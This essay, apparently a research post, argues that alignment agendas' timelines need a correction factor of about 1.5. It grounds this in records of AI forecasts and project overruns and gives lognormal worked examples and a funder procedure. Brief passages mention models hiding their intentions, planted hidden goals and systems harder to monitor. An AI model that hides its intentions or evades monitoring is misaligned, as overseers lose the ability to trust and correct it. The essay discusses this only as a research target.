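Self-driving cars arrived much later than their makers promised. In 2016, Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride-hailing service in 2021. In 2022, it announced that it was closing Argo AI, the company developing the technology. According to Mayland's interview, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024. Experts on the panel expected that share to reach 7.3% by 2027, while Mayland expected 2.2% because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy regulators in each.

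Early predictions of general AI missed by even more. In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so it took about four times as long as they predicted. Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and 61 years later they still can't.

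AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses included predictions that radiology would end as a human job and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" forecasts, and three of the misses came from the heads of AI companies. The State of AI Report's broader record of its own year-ahead predictions has 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

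Lists like these can't measure the average bias. A prediction that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early. Someone who expected AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 was wrong too, but would probably never appear on such a list.

### How "AI 2027" has held up

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might advance step by step to superintelligence within about three years. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for general AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time is close to an inside view, so we should expect it to predict events earlier than they happen.

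Quantitative measures of AI progress at first advanced more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's writers, found in February that these measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. At those rates, progress takes 1.54 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. The February figure depends on the weighting, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories already gave 75%.

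METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human research teams to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

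METR's estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. So far, the scenario has predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the measures its writers graded, but it may have underestimated the acceleration that matters most to its later stages. It is too early to say whether the scenario was too fast or too slow overall.

### Were the forecasts biased overall?

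The bias depends on the subject and the forecaster. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was.

People who follow AI closely have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, with the results at the end of 2025:

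| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

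Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasters underestimated revenue by the largest proportion, so the bias isn't limited to benchmarks. An outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

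Over the past five years, outsiders have mostly predicted that AI capabilities would arrive later than they did. For cars that must drive safely in real cities, and for general AI as people imagined it in the 1960s, the errors were much larger and the predicted dates were too early.

### Why teams can be late when the field is early

AI capabilities can arrive sooner than forecast even while individual teams finish later than they planned. A capabilities forecast estimates when anyone will reach a result by any method, whereas a team's schedule covers only its own task, usually by a method it has already chosen.

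Suppose ten teams try to solve the same problem and each expects to need two years. Their actual durations are independent and lognormal, with a median of three years and a σ of 0.5, which is about the scatter in Lichtenberg's research records. Each team then has a 79% chance of missing its date. But the chance that at least one team finishes within two years is

1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 90%

The median time to the first success is about 17 months. Even if each team had only a 40% chance of ever succeeding, the chance of a solution within two years would be 58%. Correcting a typical team's schedule to three years would therefore give a forecast that is good for that team but too late for the field. The advantage of having multiple teams shrinks if their attempts aren't independent, for example because they all lack the same idea.

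Growing investment has a similar effect. If a result needs 12 years of work at today's rate, but the field doubles its effort every year, it takes about 3.2 years. This assumes that extra people and computers speed up progress in proportion, which they often don't. Even when they don't, a forecast that ignores the growth will be much too late.

The Navier–Stokes problem illustrates the difference. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI released its solution about 20 months after he spoke. DeepMind's own project had apparently missed the date, but a solution still arrived only about two months later than Hassabis had suggested.

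Self-driving cars were late even though they also had growing investment, many competing companies and more than one technical approach. The difference is probably that cars need to be more reliable, since a model can set a record by answering half the MATH questions, but a car that can handle only half of all junctions is useless.

### Will alignment research also beat its forecasts?

Alignment research might also move faster than expected, but the record on capabilities doesn't show that it will. Several groups work on alignment, and a good enough method from any of them would help, so an outsider's forecast for the field could be later than the actual date, even though no single team's agenda would finish sooner as a result.

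AI has advanced fastest where a computer can easily check success. Lean can verify a proof of 17 million lines, and a benchmark gives a score within hours. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a model is hiding its intentions. A method for keeping powerful AI under control may also have to work in nearly every case, as a self-driving car must.

Of the four benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest, progress fell short of the forecast only on the one closest to a safety property, which tested models on images altered to fool them. This is one result from one year, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that safety will keep up. OpenAI wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

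Outsiders' forecasts of alignment results would be better evidence, if researchers scored them the way they have scored forecasts of capabilities. For example, researchers could ask forecasters what share of planted hidden goals an independent team will detect in a leading model by a given date. Because the answer is a percentage, the forecasts could prove too high or too low. The few alignment targets with known results can't replace such forecasts, because the teams set those targets for themselves.

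### Will AI assistance shorten the research?

AI assistance will probably shorten parts of alignment research. In its September report, OpenAI found that between January and July 2026 its agents generally became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty, but still needed a lot of human steering, especially on complex tasks. An AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

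Alignment teams also write code and monitor training runs, so they should benefit from better agents. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rates understate the agents' improvement if researchers now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. The rates also cover all of OpenAI's research, so they don't show how well agents do on alignment.

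A completed task does not show how much sooner a project will finish. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and high-level planning still made up a minimal share of its agents' output.

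An alignment team can reasonably expect AI to speed up its engineering. But to claim that its whole agenda will finish sooner, it needs records of how long comparable alignment projects took with and without AI tools. Impressions aren't enough, because the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### Is less time available?

This inference is the best supported of the three. If AI capabilities tend to arrive before outsiders expect them, the systems that need alignment may also arrive early. But the inference requires that the milestones reached early lead towards such systems. Olympiad medals are a weak sign of that, and AI that carries out AI research is a much stronger one, because it can speed up the development of later systems.

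Having less time for research doesn't mean the research will take less time. Suppose a team expects to finish a method in four years and expects the systems that need it in six. If the work takes six years and the systems arrive in four, the method comes two years late. Each error makes the other more harmful, so evidence of one is no reason to ignore the other.

A forecaster should also avoid counting the same surprise twice. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, largely because coding agents had improved faster than expected. Someone who starts from the new date and then moves it another year earlier because past forecasts underestimated progress would be using much of the same evidence again.

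Forecasts of the time available also differ by far more than any such adjustment. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI that could outperform most professionals at desk work to arrive in 2050, if it arrived this century. That is more than 20 years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace the best human research teams, though the two forecasts use different definitions.

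## How large a correction should an alignment agenda's timeline receive?

A reasonable starting point is to multiply the team's estimate by 1.5, then check whether the decision would change at 1.3 or 2.5. Nobody has measured the right factor for alignment research, so 1.5 is a judgement based on other kinds of work. It corrects only for delay, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of success separately.

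### The candidate factors

| Source | Sample | Quantity measured | Actual ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moløkken and Jørgensen | Ten software surveys | Mean effort or cost | 1.3–1.4 |
| Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues | 193 software projects in three samples | Mean calendar time | 1.2 |
| Marshall and Meckling | 10 weapon systems | Mean time until entering service | 1.54 |
| HM Treasury | 1 British development project | Time after the main contract | 1.54 |
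| Greig and colleagues | 401 energy and industrial projects | Mean calendar time | 1.5 |
| Van de Schoot and colleagues | Dutch doctorates | Mean time against a standard contract | 1.2 |
| Mansfield and colleagues | 144 projects at two drug companies | Mean calendar time, by type of project | 1.3–3.2 |
| Anthropic | 6 security, misuse and policy goals | Median calendar time | 1.0 |

The apparent agreement between the software surveys, the weapon systems and the Treasury's uplift on a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5 is weak evidence, because they measure different things. The software figure measures hours or money, the weapons figure measures years from an early estimate, and the Treasury's figure measures time only from when the government awards the main contract. The two figures of 1.54 match by coincidence. If overrun ratios scatter with a σ of 0.5, a single project with a ratio of 1.54 could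 easily come from a class whose median is anywhere between 0.6 and 4.1.

Most of the figures are also means, while the calculation below needs a median. With a σ of 0.5, a mean of 1.5 implies a median of about 1.3. But these samples mostly contain finished projects, and novel work tends to run later. A median of 1.5 is a compromise.

### Factors that writers on AI have proposed

In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, forecasters disagreed about whether to lengthen a forecast by multiplying it or by adding a fixed number of years. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the planning fallacy affects forecasts built by imagining a series of steps, but not forecasts that extrapolate a trend. Nobody halves the slope of falling solar prices to allow for delays, for example. Kokotajlo could easily picture general AI arriving in 2025, about two years away, so he doubled the time and made 2027 his median.

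According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates AI research and development is now the end of 2028. If that date proves right and the two milestones are similar enough to compare, the original timeline should have been about 2.5 times as long.

An alignment agenda is usually a series of steps, so by Kokotajlo's reasoning its schedule needs correcting. Multiplying the estimate generally makes more sense than adding a fixed amount of time, because three extra years would be far too much for a three-month experiment. Adding is better for a delay of known length, such as the six months it takes to hire a team.

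John Wentworth's *The Plan* adds time to the schedule for a fallback. If dangerous AI were about to arrive, Wentworth would stop working on theory and assemble an alignment method from whatever researchers understood by then. He expects this to take less than 12 months but allows 18 to 24, citing the planning fallacy, safety margins and time to iterate. This is at least 1.5 to 2 times his estimate, though part of the increase is a safety margin rather than a correction for bias. For the main agenda, he expects a workable research paradigm in about five years and mentions no such allowance.

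Neither Kokotajlo nor Wentworth derives a factor from the records of past projects, so their proposals add little to the evidence in the table.

### One agenda, worked in full

Suppose the leader of an agenda expects it to take 3 years, and a reviewer gives it a 40% chance of succeeding. Assume overrun ratios among agendas that succeed are lognormal, with a median of 1.5 and a σ of 0.5. All these inputs are illustrative. The σ is close to the scatter in Lichtenberg's research records, but nobody knows the right value for alignment.

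The chance of success by year t is 0.4 × F(t/3), where F is the share of successful projects whose overrun ratio is no higher than t/3. At year 3 that ratio is 1, and

ln(1 / 1.5) / 0.5 = −0.81

Year 3 is therefore 0.81 standard deviations below the median on the logarithmic scale. About 21% of successful projects finish by then, so the chance of success by year 3 is 0.4 × 21%, or 8%. At year 6 the ratio is 2, about 72% of successful projects have finished, and the chance of success by then is 29%.

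The table changes one input at a time:

| Inputs | By year 3 | By year 6 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio 1.5, σ 0.5, 40% chance of success | 8% | 29% | 38% |
| Median ratio 1.3 | 12% | 32% | 39% |
| Median ratio 2.5 | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| σ of 0.25 | 2% | 35% | 40% |
| σ of 1 | 14% | 25% | 32% |
| 20% chance of ever succeeding | 4% | 14% | 19% |
| 60% chance of ever succeeding | 13% | 43% | 57% |

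At year 3, the median ratio and σ matter most. Varying either one across its range moves the result by 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 8 for the chance of ever succeeding. By year 6, the chance of ever succeeding matters most, moving the result by 29 points, compared with 19 for the median ratio. By year 10, it moves the result by 38 points, and the other two inputs move it by about 10 each. These comparisons depend on how wide a range the reviewer considers plausible for each input. For a reviewer who was sure that the chance of success was between 35% and 45%, the median ratio would still matter most at year 6.

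A wider scatter (a larger σ) raises the chance of success by year 3 but lowers it by year 6. The median finishing time is 4.5 years, so only unusually fast projects succeed by year 3, and a wider scatter means more of them. It also means more very slow projects, which are still unfinished at year 6.

### Adjusting the factor for a particular agenda

The size of the correction should depend mostly on the kind of work. Extending a working evaluation to a new model is similar to earlier projects, so a factor of 1.2 or 1.3 may be enough. Developing a new method needs a factor nearer 2. If an agenda includes both kinds of work, each part can have its own factor. For example, if a team expects to spend one year building test models and two years looking for a way to detect hidden goals, factors of 1.3 and 2 give 1.3 + 4 = 5.3 years, about 1.8 times the original estimate.

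For work that depends on a discovery, the reviewer should also lower the estimated chance of success. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) distinguishes problems that can be solved with enough money and people, such as the Apollo Moon landings, from problems that need a new way of thinking. A team that needs a new way of thinking can't count on hiring to get back on schedule.

AI tools may shorten some kinds of work more than others. In 2026 David Demitri Africa tentatively estimated that well-defined mathematical and theoretical work may be automated 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. Williams reported that an Anthropic mathematician and the company's model Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the lag may already be shorter where a computer can check the result. Even a full year's lag would not justify giving theoretical agendas a much larger correction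 factor.

The correction factor should come from past estimates made at the same stage as the new one, and it applies only to the remaining work. If a team has spent one year on a three-year plan and expects to need two more, a factor of 1.5 gives a corrected total of 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4 years. Multiplying the whole plan by 1.5 would give 4.5 years, because it would also extend the year already spent.

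The size of the correction should also depend on who made the estimate. The essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider, who is often less optimistic and more accurate than the people doing the work. Outsiders without that experience can be too pessimistic, as the observers in Buehler and colleagues' study were. If an outsider has already based an estimate on similar projects, multiplying it by 1.5 would correct the same bias twice. An estimate needs a larger correction if a funder chose it because it gave the earliest date for a result.

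A detailed plan doesn't justify a smaller correction. The Alignment Forum's entry on the planning fallacy cites studies in which more detailed plans were more optimistic, and advises against adding up estimates for sub-tasks. The evidence is mixed, since planners in another experiment underestimated less when they had a detailed specification, but even a detailed plan leaves out the tasks nobody has thought of.

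Reviewers also need to ask whether an estimate already includes an allowance for delay. Wentworth's 18 to 24 months does, so a funder who multiplied it by 1.5 would correct for delay twice and get 27 to 36 months. The funder should apply the multiplier to the original 12 months instead.

The team's own record is the best source for a factor, but a few projects can mislead. Suppose similar teams have a median ratio of 1.5, while this team's past projects typically had a ratio of 2. If teams' typical ratios differ from one another by about a third, and single projects scatter with a σ of 0.5, the team's record should get a weight of roughly

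n / (n + 3)

where n is the number of past projects. With three projects the weight is one half. Because these are ratios, the reviewer averages them by multiplying, so the factor is √(1.5 × 2), or 1.7. With nine projects the weight is three quarters and the factor is 1.9. The 3 in the formula follows from the assumed spreads, and a funder with enough records could calculate it.

The record should include work that hasn't reached its goal. *The Plan* dates from 2021, so its five years end around now. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) reported one major theoretical advance, a mathematical account of the information about a system that different observers would all find useful. The team was then looking for the next advance, in an area he called "wide open". One commenter thought progress looked slow given how close Wentworth had said he believed he was, but hadn't followed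 the work in detail since mid-2024. The final overrun ratio isn't known yet, but a reviewer should still apply a larger correction factor to a new estimate from this team than if the paradigm had arrived on time.

### Choosing between agendas when time is limited

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that many plans should pay off before AI transforms the world, because the transformation would probably disrupt plans that mature later. If so, applying the same correction to every agenda can still change which ones are worth funding.

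Suppose two agendas are estimated to take 2 and 5 years, and 6 years are available. Multiplying both estimates by 1.5 gives 3 and 7.5 years. The shorter agenda still finishes first, but the longer one no longer finishes in time. If the correction factor varies by kind of work, it can also change which agenda finishes first. For example, a theoretical agenda estimated at 2 years with a factor of 3 would take 6 years, while an engineering agenda estimated at 4 years with a factor of 1.3 would take 5.2.

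The corrected dates are medians, so the longer agenda could still finish within 6 years. Suppose it has a 70% chance of ever succeeding and the shorter one has a 30% chance. With a σ of 0.5 and no correction, the chance of success within 6 years is 45% for the longer agenda and 30% for the shorter. With a median ratio of 1.5, these chances fall to 23% and 28%. Applying the same correction to both agendas changes which is more likely to succeed within 6 years, because the shorter one had time to spare.

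The answer also depends on how much time there is:

| Time available | Shorter agenda | Longer agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6% | Less than 1% |
| 6 years | 28% | 23% |
| 10 years | 30% | 50% |

Two years is roughly the time until Kokotajlo's median date. A funder who is unsure of the date can average over several. If the funder sees a 25% chance of having 2 years, a 50% chance of 6 and a 25% chance of 10, the shorter agenda has a 23% chance of succeeding in time and the longer one 24%. The two agendas are about equally good, though the shorter one looked better when the funder considered only the 6-year case.

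*When you plan according to your AI timelines should you put*, a forum post, proposes planning around the futures in which alignment eventually succeeds. It puts the median timeline for those futures at about 30 years, which it calls a very cursory estimate. The example gives the proposal some support, since just over half of the longer agenda's chance of success comes from the 10-year case. But the average already gives that case its proper weight, and a funder who assumed that 10 years were available would overstate the longer agenda's chance by a factor of two.

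A research lead can also work backwards from a date. If 6 years are available and developers need a year to put a finished method into use, 5 years remain for the research. Dividing by a correction factor of 1.5 gives 3.3 years. An agenda estimated to take longer than that will probably be too late even if it succeeds.

### Is any single factor false precision?

Estimates of the whole alignment problem are very rough. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses estimates made largely by AI models to put alignment at 10–20% done after 3,600 to 27,000 person-years of work. If the rest takes effort in proportion, it will require 14,400 to 243,000 person-years. The top of that range is about 17 times the bottom, so the choice between a correction factor of 1.3 and one of 1.5 can seem unimportant.

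The objection is right about small differences. In the worked example, moving from 1.5 to 1.3 raises the chance of success by year 6 from 29% to 32%, and hardly any decision should depend on that. Forecasting a 3-year agenda is also a much smaller task than forecasting alignment as a whole.

A reviewer who refuses to choose a correction factor is in effect using 1.0, which would put the chance of success by year 3 at 20% instead of 8%. Most of the evidence from other fields suggests that 1.0 is too low, though it doesn't show which higher number is right. Reporting results for 1.3, 1.5 and 2.5 corrects the estimate and shows the uncertainty.

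### Would correction discourage worthwhile long projects?

Correcting timelines could lead funders to wrongly reject longer agendas, especially if they reject every agenda whose corrected date falls after a cut-off. The 5-year agenda above would fail a 6-year cut-off, although it has a 23% chance of succeeding in time. Funders can avoid this mistake by comparing each agenda's chance of succeeding in time. The longer agenda may also be worth more if it succeeds, in which case funders should weigh the value of each result as well as its chance.

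An agenda with useful partial results can be a good investment even if it never reaches its final goal. Wentworth, for example, expects incremental gains in understanding to be worth more than other work until about 18 to 24 months before dangerous AI arrives. The argument is weaker for agendas whose early results aren't useful on their own, so a funder can ask for examples of what the team would have to show after two years.

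More time might also become available. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo proposes replacing the race between AI companies with about a decade of slower, more open development. If governments adopted something like this, the longer agenda would be clearly better than the shorter one, and funding only short agendas would have left the field with little to build on.

These are reasons to fund some long projects with a realistic schedule. Funding them based on an optimistic schedule would also mislead anyone who plans to use the results.

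### Does the chance of success matter more than the delay?

For distant dates, most of the uncertainty is about whether the project will succeed at all, as the worked example shows. Most projects that were going to succeed would have finished by then, so extra time adds little to the chance of success. But for a date close to the team's own estimate, most of the uncertainty is about timing, so a funder who ignores delay will expect results much too soon.

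A wrong answer may also be worse than a late one. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hard because mistakes would be lethal, as well as because time is short. As an example of a mistaken consensus, it notes that people long agreed that the Sun went around the Earth, until Galileo's telescope provided evidence against it. Alignment researchers could likewise agree on a method that doesn't work.

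The chance of success in the formula must therefore be the chance that the method works, which is lower than the chance that the team announces a solution. If the team has a 40% chance of ever announcing one, and a quarter of such announcements would be wrong, the correct input is 30%. The chance of success by year 6 then falls from 29% to 22%.

Outside forecasters can help with this estimate. NMorrison (2023), in *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about OpenAI's four-year goal. By September 2025, the forecast from 215 people was a 1% chance that OpenAI would announce success by the end of June 2027. OpenAI had already disbanded the team by then, which the forecasters could take into account. Multiplying the original four years by 1.5 would have given a date in 2029 without accounting for the loss of the project's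 staff. However, the question covers only an announcement, so it has the same weakness as a team's own claim of success.

### A procedure for a funder or research lead

1. Ask the team for a result that an outsider could check, and for the time it would take with a 50% chance, assuming that the work succeeds. Ask how much padding the answer includes and remove it.
2. Separate the engineering from the steps that depend on a discovery. Ask someone outside the team for the chance that every necessary discovery will come and that the finished method will work.
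3. Choose a factor before looking at how it affects the decision. Use the records of the team and of similar projects if they exist, and otherwise start from 1.5.
4. Calculate the chance of success by each date that matters, allowing for the time needed to put the result into use. Repeat with factors of 1.3 and 2.5, and with a higher and a lower chance of success.
5. If the decision stays the same throughout, make it. If it changes, consider funding a pilot of a few months, aimed at whichever input changed the answer.
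6. Record the original estimate and the corrected one, and update both at each milestone. If the 3-year agenda in the example is still unfinished after 6 years, its chance of ever succeeding has dropped from 40% to about 16%, and the funder should reconsider it before granting an extension.
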